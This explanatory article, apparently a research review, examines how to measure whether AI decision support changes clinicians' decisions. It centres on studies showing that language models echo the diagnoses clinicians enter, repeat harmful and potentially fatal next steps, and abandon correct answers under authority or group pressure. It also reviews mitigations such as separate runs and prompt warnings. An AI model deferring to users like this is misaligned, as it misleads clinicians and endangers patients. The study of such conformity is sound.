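# Does an AI system's advice change what clinicians decide? Measuring influence when the clinician's own input to the system is unclear

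## Why does agreement between a clinician and an AI system not show that the advice had an effect?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians (doctors, nurses and others who treat patients) advice about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis, a treatment plan, an alert, or a comment on something the clinician has written. Some systems are prediction models, which calculate a risk or rank treatments from data in the medical record. Others are large language models, which take in and produce text, so they can respond to a note or a question. Either way, the clinician makes the final decision. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of US physicians had at least one AI application in their practice. Most of that use was for summaries and paperwork, but 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

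Counting how often a clinician's decision matches an AI system's advice does not show whether the advice had an effect, because the clinician has often told the system what they think before it advises them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated one such system, AI Consult, in the Nairobi clinics of Penda Health. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in a key field of the electronic record (complaint, notes, investigations, diagnosis, medications) and moves on, the software sends everything entered so far to a language model. The model returns a green, yellow or red rating, a reason for it and an action to consider. If the clinician then changes a decision, the model runs again. The model has therefore already received the clinician's diagnosis when it comments on it.

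### The chain from opinion to result

Five links connect what a clinician thinks to what a researcher reports:

- O, the initial opinion: what the clinician would decide, or did record, before seeing any advice.
- C, the clinician input: whatever the system receives that carries the clinician's own judgement, such as a suspected diagnosis, a draft plan, a note or a test order.
- A, the advice: the diagnosis, plan, alert or comment that the system shows to the clinician.
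- D, the final decision: what the clinician decides after the advice has appeared, or after the moment at which it would have appeared.
- M, the measured result: what researchers count after text processing, meaning every automatic step that summarises, rewrites, extracts, codes or grades the text on its way to them.

The events occur in the order O → C → A → D → M. The patient's facts, X, come before all of them and affect both the clinician's opinion and the system's advice. Independent advice depends only on X, while input-informed advice also depends on C. In a clinic like Penda's, a clinician might suspect pneumonia (O), enter it in the diagnosis field (C), receive a yellow alert (A) and keep the diagnosis (D). Months later, a reviewer would grade the stored record of the visit (M).

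Agreement is a match between the advice (A) and the decision (D), whatever caused it. Much of it arises without any contact between clinician and system, because both respond to the same patient. In *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2020) entered the records of 165 lung cancer patients into Watson, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. Its recommendations matched the actual treatment in 73.3% of cases. The doctors had already treated these patients, so Watson could not have influenced their decisions.

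*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of overlap for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors treat sepsis with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Across 6,928 past patients, the model's recommendations matched 67.6% of the original clinicians' fluid decisions and 90.5% of their vasopressor decisions. Again, none of the clinicians had seen the advice. However, the model had received their earlier treatment decisions for the same patients, a form of clinician input that isn't typed into a prompt.

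### Influence as a comparison

Influence is the difference between the clinician's final decision when shown the advice and the decision the same clinician would have made with it hidden. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) labels these decisions D(1) and D(0). The advice influenced the decision if D(1) differs from D(0). Only one of the two happens in any single case, so researchers compare groups of cases. They show the advice in a random selection of cases, and in the rest they hide it or run the system in shadow mode, which stores the advice without showing it.

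Their own trial took place in a court, which poses the same problem. Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decided whether to demand cash bail from arrested people, and in a random selection of hearings they were shown an algorithm's recommendation. Their decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and in 69.9% when it was hidden, so showing it added 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Most of the agreement therefore can't be attributed to the advice.

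Even that difference is only a net figure. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) sorts people by the decisions they would make under each possible recommendation and under none. Some always comply with the recommendation, and others always defy it by doing the opposite. If advice moves some decisions towards the recommendation and others away from it, the two effects partly cancel in the agreement rate, though both are influence.

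Low agreement can also hide a large effect. Sivaraman and colleagues followed their look at past records with an experiment in which 228 US critical care physicians treated difficult written cases, with the advice hidden in one case chosen at random. Physicians who received a single recommended treatment chose exactly that plan 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% of unaided decisions. Most decisions therefore differed from the advice, but it shifted almost 19 in every 100 onto the recommended plan. When the recommendation was poor, physicians also seemed more inclined to choose a plan one step away from it (38.8% against 25.5% unaided, p = 0.09), as if they had started from it and corrected it, which a count of exact matches would miss. These figures cover complete plans in hard cases, while the 90.5% covers one component of treatment in all patients, so the levels are not directly comparable.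 Still, the 90.5% agreement occurred without any influence from the advice, and the much lower 26.8% occurred when the influence was substantial.

### Three routes to a match

Beyond the overlap that the patient's facts produce by themselves, agreement can come about in three ways.

The advice may change the clinician's decision. This is the link from A to D, and the rise from 8.0% to 26.8% is an example.

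The clinician and the system may agree because the clinician influenced the advice, through the link from C to A. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave language models 61 published hospital cases, first alone and then with an expert clinician's list of possible diagnoses. They told the models to analyse each case independently. The share of runs in which the model's list had at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician's rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. No clinician made any decisions in this experiment, so the whole increase came from changes in the models' answers. Lopez and colleagues point out that when a system repeats a doctor's own idea as if it had reached it independently, this is harder to notice than open flattery.

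A clinician can also give input after the system has first answered. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) starts with cases that a model gets right, then presents the model with a contrary view from one physician, three unanimous physicians or a hospital review committee. If the model adopts the contrary view and only its last answer is recorded, the record will show perfect agreement.

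Clinicians often seem to have an opinion before they consult a chatbot. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany, nine of whom described using AI to check an assessment they had already formed. One said they "really just want it confirmed". The interviews do not establish how often the trainees typed that assessment into the prompt, so they cannot show how often the advice was independent of it. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes how a mistaken guess in the prompt can shape the model's answer, which then appears to validate the guess because it is stated confidently. The paper suggests recording the clinician's and the model's judgements separately before either is shared with the other, but this safeguard is untested.

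Finally, text processing may create the match between D and M. Suppose a clinician writes "chest infection", the system suggests "pneumonia", and the software that prepares the data files both under "respiratory infection". The researcher's table then contains an agreement that did not exist in the clinic. Results can also depend on who or what grades the records. In the Penda evaluation, physicians who rated the visit records found 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult than among those without it, whereas GPT-4.1, used as a model judge (a language model that grades text in place of a human rater), found 22% fewer.

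The way data are processed can also hide an effect. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. The investigators took this as compelling evidence that doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's content. The result does count against wholesale copying, but a classifier that sorts whole notes could easily miss a changed diagnosis in a few of them.

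### An invented example with 100 cases

This example uses made-up numbers to show how echo distorts an agreement rate. A clinician sees 100 patients, forms an opinion on each and enters it into an AI system. The input-informed advice agrees with the initial opinion in 90 cases. In the other 10, the clinician adopts the advice half the time, a switch rate of 50%. If the same system had received only the facts about each patient, its independent advice would have agreed with the initial opinion in 50 cases, and the clinician would again have switched in half of the other 50.

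| | Input-informed advice | Independent advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice matches the initial opinion | 90 | 50 |
| Advice differs from it | 10 | 50 |
| Decisions changed by the advice | 5 | 25 |
| Final agreement | 95 | 75 |

Echo accounts for 40 of the 90 initial matches, since 50 would have occurred without it. It raises final agreement from 75 to 95 and lowers the number of changed decisions from 25 to 5. An evaluator who ranked the two arrangements by agreement would choose the one with echo, where the advice changed one-fifth as many decisions.

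In general, let p be the share of cases in which the advice matches the initial opinion and s the switch rate in the remainder. Then

agreement = p + (1 − p)s

changed decisions = (1 − p)s

Let p be the share of cases in which the clinician initially agrees with the system, and s the share of the remaining cases in which they switch to its advice. If s is fixed strictly between 0 and 1, a higher p raises final agreement but lowers the share of decisions that the advice changes. Final agreement alone doesn't determine p or s. In 100 cases, 95% final agreement could come from a clinician who already agreed in 95 and never switched, or from one who disagreed in all 100 and switched in 95. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a paper on how people rely on AI advice, excludes cases in which the person's first decision matches the advice, because nobody can tell from them whether the person relied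 on the system or on their own judgement.

The arithmetic assumes that clinicians never drop an opinion the advice supports and never change their minds for other reasons. It also assumes a constant switch rate, which is less plausible because clinicians might well pay less attention to a system that contradicts them half the time. Still, independent advice would change fewer decisions than the echoing advice only if its switch rate fell from 50% to below 10%. The arithmetic does not measure whether the 25 changed decisions were improvements.

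Agreement can overstate the benefit of advice, because advice that changed five decisions improved at most five, however often clinicians agreed with it. Advice can also make decisions worse. In a mammography experiment that the review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, incorrect suggestions presented as AI output cut the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly from 82.3% to 45.5%. Blame is also harder to assign when the influence of the advice is unclear. A lawyer whom Medical Economics (2026) interviewed holds that the provider must sign off on an AI recommendation, but the signature doesn't show whether an error began with the system or with the clinician, whose mistake the system repeated as advice. Hospitals may also want to claim that a human checks the system, and 14 of the 17 German trainees insisted that the decision stays with the physician, though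 three admitted to a case in which they had been at risk of strong influence. But the clinician's approval is hardly a second check if the advice repeats the clinician's own opinion.

### How clinician input becomes unclear

To separate the routes, a researcher needs to know what the system received and when. Often nobody knows, and the most common reason may be that nobody kept a record. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) notes that medicine has no standard way to record how, when, by whom and for whom AI models are used, and proposes a record with nine fields, including one for inputs. Much use also happens outside the hospital's own systems. The German trainees mostly used personal devices and free applications. In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, Petersson, Irgang and colleagues found physicians consulting unauthorised chatbots as a colleague and second opinion as early as the winter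 of 2023–24, a practice their managers may not know about. In a survey of 518 US health workers by Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells AI tools of its own, 17% had used an unauthorised tool and one in ten had done so for direct patient care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*.

Legal caution also contributes to the lack of records of what clinicians typed. The lawyers in Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News* accept that prompts may be useful for an audit but would keep them out of the clinical note, and one warns that retaining too much increases legal risk in litigation. The lawyer in Medical Economics does want physicians to document that they used AI, but that alone would not show what they typed.

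In other cases a protocol specifies the input and people depart from it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a trial in which one group of physicians was to paste both the case and their own initial answers into a language model, which then tended to repeat those answers despite instructions to analyse the case independently. Six of the 70 participants, all from that group, did not follow the procedure in every case. Some pasted only the case, and some did not open a fresh conversation for each patient, so earlier text could carry over. Without full transcripts, the investigators would have mistaken some independent advice for advice informed by the physician's answers. At Penda, some clinicians departed from the protocol by documenting visits late, when the patient might already have gone to collect medicines, so the plan they entered had already been carried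 out.

Text that looks like plain observation can also contain a clinician's opinion. The developers of a model for children's respiratory disease, described in *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework*, replaced diagnostic words in the notes with a neutral placeholder. They then removed the chest examination field because phrases such as "wheeze present" still revealed the diagnosis. Notes can also reflect decisions already made. *From Sentiment to Signal* gives the example of language about comfort-focused care, and says researchers should verify that every note was written before the prediction was made. Software also now drafts notes from recorded consultations. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* compares such drafts with clinicians' final versions in 200 notes, and finds that clinicians shorten, move and delete material. Someone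 who has only the final version cannot easily tell which sentences reflect the clinician's judgement.

Finally, the record may change after the advice. If a clinician reads an alert and corrects the diagnosis field, the corrected diagnosis looks like the original one. A researcher who mistakes it for the initial opinion will count a changed decision as prior agreement. Penda's database let its managers see the model's inputs, its outputs and the final documentation. Elsewhere, the order of events may be recorded only in the audit log. According to *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*, nearly all electronic record systems keep the edit history of entries in this log, which ordinary users cannot see.

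## How much of the advice is the clinician's own opinion coming back?

Some of the agreement between a clinician's opinion and a language model's advice occurs because the model repeats the opinion it was given, and the rest would have occurred anyway. Researchers can estimate how much of the agreement is repetition by running the model on the same patient with and without the clinician's opinion. The difference between the two sets of advice is the opinion's contribution. This comparison isolates the effect of the clinician's input on the advice (C → A), regardless of what the clinician then decides.

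### The Tool to Teammate trial

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) provides one such comparison, almost by accident. The trial was designed to test whether physicians do better when an AI gives its opinion before theirs or after it. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, spent an hour on up to six written patient cases. For each case they named three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps, such as tests. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with long instructions on how to collaborate.

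The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted the case into the system, read its five diagnoses and seven next steps, and then answered. The 43 in the AI-second group answered first, using references such as PubMed or Google but no AI, and then pasted in the case and their answers. The instructions called for the system to analyse the case by itself, then compare its ideas with the physician's and label the source of each. The physician could then keep the original answers or revise them.

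Two physicians graded each set of answers without knowing whether a person or the AI had written it. The AI-second group averaged 75% before seeing any advice and 82% afterwards. The AI-first group averaged 85%, and the AI alone 87%. The 3-point gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

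The AI-second group had recorded an initial opinion, so the investigators could compare each case before and after the advice. On the four-point scale for final diagnosis and next steps, the score rose after the advice in 52 of 146 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in the rest. Eight cases went from no marks to full marks, and all but one of the falls were by a single point. Physicians changed their answers after consulting the system, but no group in the trial revised its answers without advice, so some of these changes might have happened anyway.

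In the transcripts, the system appeared to be repeating the pasted answers despite its instructions. The investigators therefore drew 29 cases from each group, all from the same two vignettes, and checked how many of a physician's three initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list. The AI-first system had not received any physician's opinion, so they compared its lists with the initial diagnoses of AI-second physicians on the same vignettes.

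All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 3% of the AI-first cases and 48% of the AI-second cases. For next steps, the figures were 24% and 52%. The same system analysed the same vignettes, so the percentages should have been similar if the pasted opinions had not affected its output.

A language model generates each word from all the text it has received. An instruction to disregard a passage doesn't remove it from that text, which may be why the instruction failed. The check covered only 29 cases, 3% of which is a single case. The investigators devised it after the trial and used GPT-4o to match the diagnoses. But a difference of 13 cases out of 29 is too large to attribute to chance.

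Seeing the AI repeat their own diagnoses may also have made physicians more confident. In the AI-second group, 97% agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses, although in nearly half of the sampled cases the AI's list contained everything they had just pasted in. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because 96% of the AI-first group agreed too.

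Putting the AI first prevents echo, but the physician then never forms an opinion uninfluenced by the advice. Everett and colleagues suspect that advice is more persuasive when it arrives before a physician has finished thinking. This greater persuasiveness could explain the AI-first group's 8.9-point advantage as well as better advice could, because the AI scored higher than unaided physicians and following it closely would have raised their scores.

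### Measuring echo

Lopez and colleagues, who include several of the trial's investigators, built a much larger experiment around this comparison. It had five steps:

1. They collected 78 Case Records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a series in which hospital specialists reason through a difficult patient. They excluded 17, mostly because the opening description did not contain enough information to reach the diagnosis, and cut the other 61 off before any doctor's reasoning began.
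2. From the published discussion of each case, they compiled an expert opinion, consisting of a list of diagnoses that included the right one and a list of next steps. They then made a misleading version by deleting the right diagnosis and replacing the next steps with poor ones that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest.
3. They chose eight models and ran them in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much intermediate reasoning a model produced before answering.
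4. Each configuration analysed every case 20 times from the vignette alone, 20 times with the expert opinion and 20 times with the misleading one. That made 1,220 runs per condition. The instructions came from the Tool to Teammate trial.
5. A model judge, GPT-5.1, checked which of the clinician's items appeared in each answer.

The measure of echo is then

echo = overlap after exposure − overlap without exposure

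where overlap is the share of the clinician's items that appear in the model's answer, averaged over runs.

Suppose a clinician lists six diagnoses. From the vignette alone, the model names three of them on average, an overlap of 50%. After receiving the list, it names five, or 83%. Echo is the difference between the two, 33 percentage points or two diagnoses. A researcher who didn't subtract the first overlap would attribute all five to echo, including three that the model would have named anyway.

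This correction makes a large difference in the real data. The share of runs that had at least three diagnoses in common with the expert's list was 65.8% without exposure to the list and 93.5% after it, so most of the final overlap was not echo. For next steps, the share with at least three in common rose from 20.3% to 53.8%, so most of the final overlap came from exposure.

The formula gives an average and cannot show whether the clinician's input caused a particular answer. If a model names pneumonia in 10 of 20 runs without the clinician's suggestion and in 18 of 20 with it, the suggestion accounts for eight of the 18 mentions, but nobody can tell which eight. If a model already lists 80% of the clinician's items without seeing them, exposure can raise that share by at most 20 percentage points, so a low figure may mean that the model is independent or only that there was little room for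 an increase.

### Effects of expert and misleading opinions

All 21 configurations moved towards the expert, but by very different amounts. Overlap in diagnoses rose by 10.6 points for Gemini 3 Pro on its low reasoning setting and by 48.5 for a version of Qwen3 without extended reasoning. Overlap in next steps rose by 7.2 points for Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting and by 53.0 for GPT-4o.

Lopez and colleagues also gave GPT-4o opinions that physicians had written in the Tool to Teammate trial. They excluded 25 that contained neither the right diagnosis nor the steps needed to reach it. With the remaining 67, the share of runs with at least three diagnoses in common rose from 8.3% to 79.4%. This gap, measured with 20 runs per opinion, was even wider than the one in the original 58-case check, so the earlier result was not due to the small sample.

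Expert opinions made the models more accurate. The share of runs in which the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in the list rose by 20.4 percentage points on average, and every configuration improved, by 9.2 to 44.2 points. Misleading opinions reduced that share by 5.4 points on average, with a statistically clear loss in 14 of the 21 configurations. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, Llama 3.3 lost 17.2 and GPT-5 without reasoning lost 10.4, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. Thirteen of the configurations are settings of three models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5), so the 5.4-point average depends heavily on which configurations were tested and is a poor guide to any particular system.

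The average also hides differences between patients. When GPT-4o received the 25 poor opinions from the trial, which covered five vignettes, it still named the right diagnosis every time on three of the vignettes. Its success rate fell from 100% to 77.5% on a fourth and from 90% to 2.2% on the fifth. Nine of the 14 physicians who had submitted opinions on that last vignette had missed the diagnosis, so a reliable second opinion would have been especially useful there. But eight of 12 physicians were also wrong on one of the vignettes where the model was unaffected, so the physicians' difficulty with a vignette doesn't predict the model's.

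Clinicians judged that 246 of the misleading next steps could harm patients, and graded the harm on a World Health Organization scale from mild harm to death. Averaged across configurations, the models repeated 58.4% of the mild steps at least once in 20 runs, along with 54.6% of the moderate, 41.0% of the severe and 32.1% of the potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting repeated 11.1%.

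These percentages have no baseline subtracted, and they count a step even if it appears in only one run out of 20. By this count, Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting repeated 39.0% of the mild steps. But exposure raised its average overlap with the harmful steps by no more than about half a point, so it would apparently have suggested most of the repeated steps occasionally without a clinician's input. For GPT-4o, exposure raised the overlap by 34.2 points. A hospital that looked only at repeated steps would learn that both models sometimes give dangerous advice, but not that clinicians' mistakes were a major cause for GPT-4o and hardly a cause for Gemini 3 Pro.

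### Reasoning or copying?

The 20.4-point gain from expert opinions is hard to interpret because the right diagnosis was always on the expert's list. A model might use the list to analyze the case more carefully, or it might copy an answer from it.

An improvement in GPT-4o's list after it sees the expert's list is not evidence of better reasoning, because copying alone would produce a large gain. GPT-4o included the right diagnosis in 56.6% of runs by itself and in 91.7% after seeing the expert's list. A program with no medical knowledge would have reached 100% by pasting the expert's entire list below GPT-4o's answer.

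Planting wrong items helps to separate the two. A model that copies without regard to content should take up bad suggestions as readily as good ones. GPT-4o's overlap rose by 53.0 points for the expert's next steps and by 34.2 for the harmful ones. Gemini 3 Pro's rose by 7.2 points on its high setting for the expert's steps and by at most about 0.5 for the harmful ones. As a rough model, let

uptake of right items = c + r

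uptake of wrong items = c

where c is copying that ignores content and r is the additional uptake of items because they are right. For GPT-4o, c is 34.2 and r is 18.8, so almost two-thirds of its uptake of good suggestions looks like blind copying. For Gemini 3 Pro, c is close to zero and nearly all of its smaller uptake looks like selection.

These estimates depend on right and wrong items having been equally easy to copy. Some harmful steps may have looked implausible enough to reject after a superficial check, in which case c is too low for the good steps. A model that already proposes many good steps also has fewer left to adopt. The right and wrong steps came in separate runs, and the wrong ones accompanied a list of diagnoses without the correct answer. A cleaner test would mix right and wrong items of similar plausibility in one randomly ordered list.

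Even that test could not show whether a model had worked out a diagnosis or recognised it on the clinician's list. Recognition requires medical knowledge, and it may help the patient. But a clinician who treats the recognised diagnosis as an independent second opinion would still be mistaken about where the idea came from.

Each misleading list was the expert's list of diagnoses with the right one removed. Given these lists, the models performed worse on average than they did with no list at all. If the expert's list had helped by pointing the models towards the relevant area of medicine, some of the benefit should have remained. This suggests that the gain depended on having the answer in the prompt, although Lopez and colleagues added poor next steps at the same time, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit.

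There is also evidence that the systems selected from the expert's list rather than just copying it. All 21 configurations ranked the right diagnosis first more often when given the expert's opinion. In an example that Lopez and colleagues print, the right diagnosis, pernicious anaemia, comes second of six on the expert's list, so copying that list in order would not have put it first. Still, choosing among six candidates is much easier than choosing among all the diseases that might explain a patient's symptoms. Lopez and colleagues conclude that no experiment can fully separate reasoning from repetition if the opinion it supplies contains the right answer.

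The same problem affects other findings that clinicians can improve a model's advice. Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Physician input improves generative artificial intelligence models' diagnostic performance in solving complex clinical cases*, gave models the diagnoses that resident physicians had suggested for 35 hospital cases. With the pooled lists of several physicians, the models included the right diagnosis more often and ranked it first more often. A single physician's list sometimes improved the result and sometimes made it worse.

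Pooling makes it more likely that someone has named the right diagnosis, so copying could produce this pattern. But a pooled list can also contain information that one opinion lacks, such as which diagnoses several physicians considered independently. Not every system should exclude clinician input, which may improve the advice but also make it less useful as a check on the clinician.

### When the clinician and the model disagree

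Lopez and colleagues also tested what happens when a clinician objects after the model has answered. They took runs in which the right diagnosis was on the model's list and asked the model to pick the most likely diagnosis. A simulated clinician then argued for the right diagnosis if the model had picked wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had picked correctly.

Corrigibility is the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrects after a sound argument. Resilience is the share of initially correct answers that it keeps after a misleading one. A model that changes its answer after every argument would score 100% on corrigibility and 0% on resilience, and one that never changes its answer would score the reverse. Adding the two percentages and subtracting 100 roughly measures how well a model distinguishes sound arguments from misleading ones. The result is 0 for both of these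 models and 100 for a perfect one.

| Configuration | Corrigibility (%) | Resilience (%) | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 100.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 without extended reasoning | 93.5 | 25.4 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4 | 54.3 | 40.7 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3–27.5 | 92.7–94.4 | about 20 |
| Qwen3 with extended reasoning | 11.9 | 93.4 | 5.3 |

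GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 adopted almost any opinion the clinician argued for. Reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to mislead but also much harder to correct, and its combined score fell by about half. The scores are only a rough guide, because the cases a model initially gets wrong are probably harder than those it gets right. But they show that a model that resists wrong opinions may also resist correct ones, so its resistance doesn't prove good judgement.

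Whether the clinician gave reasons for a wrong diagnosis also mattered, but reasons didn't always make it more persuasive. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a correct answer in 45.7% of runs when the clinician gave supporting reasons and in 16.5% when the clinician only named the wrong diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up a correct answer less often with reasons (42.9%) than without them (73.9%). Perhaps Claude examines the claim when given reasons but treats a bare statement as an expert's verdict, though the experiment didn't test this.

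*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, from August 2026, tests GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-plus, on 308 multiple-choice medical questions. When a physician offered GPT-4o a wrong answer with a fabricated argument, it abandoned 31.2% of its correct answers. When the physician offered the right answer with a valid argument, it corrected 93.5% of its wrong ones. Without an argument, it abandoned 1.2% of its correct answers and corrected 19.6% of its wrong ones. GPT-4o therefore responds to the quality of an argument, but not reliably enough to avoid abandoning correct answers.

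The 31.2% is far below the 97.0% of correct answers that GPT-4o abandoned in the experiment by Lopez and colleagues. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Lopez and colleagues used difficult hospital cases, chose wrong diagnoses that the published experts had found hard to dismiss, and supported each with five reasons that a clinician had reviewed. How easily a model abandons a correct answer thus depends partly on the case and the argument, so a single percentage from one test won't transfer to a clinic.

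How the prompt describes the clinician can also change the advice, even when the medical opinion stays the same. GPT-4o switched to a physician's differing answer in 2.0% of cases when the prompt attributed that answer to a medical student and in 12.8% when the prompt attributed it to a specialist. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 3.5% and 14.4%. A claimed track record had a similar effect, although the models never saw the previous cases it referred to. When the prompt described the physician as right in all nine previous cases and the model as right in none, Claude Sonnet 5 switched in 16.6% of cases, compared with 2.4% when the record was reversed.

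Clinician input can move advice away from the clinician's opinion. When the prompt attributed the correct answer to a medical student, GPT-4o's accuracy was 3.2 points lower than when the prompt gave no opinion, and Claude Sonnet 5's was 4.2 points lower. This kind of influence may reduce agreement between the clinician and the advice, so a search for matching text would miss it.

Two models abandoned correct answers more often when three physicians unanimously disagreed with them than when one did, although none of the physicians gave a reason or named an alternative. The share of correct answers abandoned rose from 2.8% to 39.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0% to 9.7% for GPT-4o, the older model.

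The models' stated confidence was little help in spotting these errors. In one test with GPT-4o, the prompt described a high-risk case with strong evidence and a physician with a perfect record. The model reported an average confidence of 91.5 out of 100 in its wrong answers and 92.0 in its correct ones.

### Ways to reduce echo

The surest way to prevent echo is to withhold the clinician's opinion until the model has answered. Software could send the patient's facts to the model in a separate conversation, store the answer and then reveal the clinician's opinion. Under the Tool to Teammate instructions, by contrast, the model had the opinion in the same conversation and was supposed to ignore it. The stored answer also shows what the model would have advised without the opinion, which is the baseline for the echo formula. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's list first when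 a model tends to conform. They warn that echo can return as soon as the system combines the two opinions, so the original answer should stay visible.

If the clinician's opinion has to be in the prompt, a warning about it can help. Lopez and colleagues tried three versions with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The first told the model that it was working with an inexperienced clinician who often makes mistakes. The second began the clinician's message with "I am not confident in my diagnostic reasoning for this case" and asked for an unbiased analysis. The third combined the two.

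Without a warning, misleading opinions had lowered the share of runs that included the right diagnosis by 10.4, 3.2 and 2.9 points in the three models. All three versions of the warning eliminated this drop for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. With the statement of uncertainty, Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the right diagnosis in 73.0% of runs, slightly more than the 70.5% from the vignette alone. Lopez and colleagues found smaller benefits when they counted only the first-ranked diagnosis, on which GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash improved little or not at all.

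The appendix's example of the misleading opinion with added uncertainty shows the expert's list, apparently by mistake. This is probably a printing error, because runs that really contained the expert's list would have produced the right diagnosis about 90% of the time, as they did in the main experiment.

The warnings preserved the large gains from expert opinions. Those gains should have disappeared if the models had started ignoring the clinician, so the warnings seem to have made the models more selective. However, in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, accuracy was lower after correct answers from a "medical student", which suggests that describing a clinician as inexperienced could also make a model reject good advice. A hospital would need to test this on its own system and consider whether to tell a model that clinicians are unsure when they are not.

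The warnings reduced the repetition of harmful steps too, but much less for the most serious ones. The following table averages the three models and, for the figures after a warning, the three versions:

| Severity of harm | Repeated in any of 20 runs: without warning → with warning (%) | Repeated in more than half of runs: without warning → with warning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 53.1 → 20.7 | 23.2 → 2.8 |
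| Moderate | 53.5 → 19.0 | 24.2 → 1.2 |
| Severe | 31.1 → 23.5 | 7.7 → 0.5 |
| Death | 29.6 → 23.5 | 3.7 → 2.9 |

The percentages imply that only 27 of the 246 steps were potentially fatal, so 3.7% is one step. GPT-5 included 40.7% of these steps at least once without a warning, and between 37.0% and 51.9% with one. A warning can therefore restore the right diagnosis to the list while dangerous next steps remain in the plan.

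Another approach is to run the model repeatedly and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of the answers. Lopez and colleagues found that, across all 21 configurations, this rule would cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, and of mild ones from 58.4% to 21.8%. It would also remove 20.5% of the expert's helpful steps, because the models had repeated those only occasionally too.

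The apparent improvement is partly due to how the researchers counted. The starting figure of 32.1% includes any step that appeared at least once in 20 runs, but a clinician normally sees one answer. Measuring how much a clinician would gain requires comparing the filtered result with the average single answer, and that reduction would probably be smaller.

Repetition also can't remove an error that a model makes consistently. With 20 independent runs, a step must appear at least 11 times to pass the filter. A step with a 40% chance of appearing in each run passes about 13% of the time, but one with a 70% chance passes about 95% of the time. If that second step is an error, it is more likely to reach the clinician after filtering than from a single run. GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps after filtering, because it had copied them in most of its runs.

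More reasoning before the answer reduced the damage from misleading opinions for some models. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning, but only 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings. Its overlap with harmful steps rose by 15.5 points without reasoning and by 4.5 to 6.5 points at the higher settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent improvement. The higher settings also produced the large drop in GPT-5's corrigibility, so a hospital that chose them to resist clinicians' errors would make it harder for clinicians to correct the model's errors.

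*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* reports that group pressure had almost no effect when the model was told that a clinical guideline supported its original answer. The share of correct answers that Claude Sonnet 5 gave up when three physicians unanimously disagreed fell from 39.8% to zero. But the models did not look up the guideline, and the experiment included only answers that were already correct. A false statement of support might protect a wrong answer just as effectively.

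## What if the system reads the clinician's suspicion from the medical record?

A clinician's opinion is fairly easy to keep out of a prompt but much harder to keep out of the medical record. Clinicians order tests because they suspect something, and the order stays in the record even if nobody writes down the suspicion. A prediction model can use an order, its timing, a drug or a phrase in a note to produce a risk score that reflects that suspicion.

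### A sepsis alert after a blood culture

Consider an invented patient and a model that recalculates the risk of sepsis every 20 minutes from everything in the record, including orders.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | A nurse reports that the patient is shivering and confused. The doctor suspects sepsis. |
| 02:10 | The doctor orders a blood culture, which looks for bacteria, and a lactate test, which can show that organs are short of oxygen. |
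| 02:20 | The model processes the two orders. Its score crosses the threshold and an alert fires. |
| 02:35 | The doctor orders antibiotics, as planned since 02:00. |
| 03:30 | The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. |

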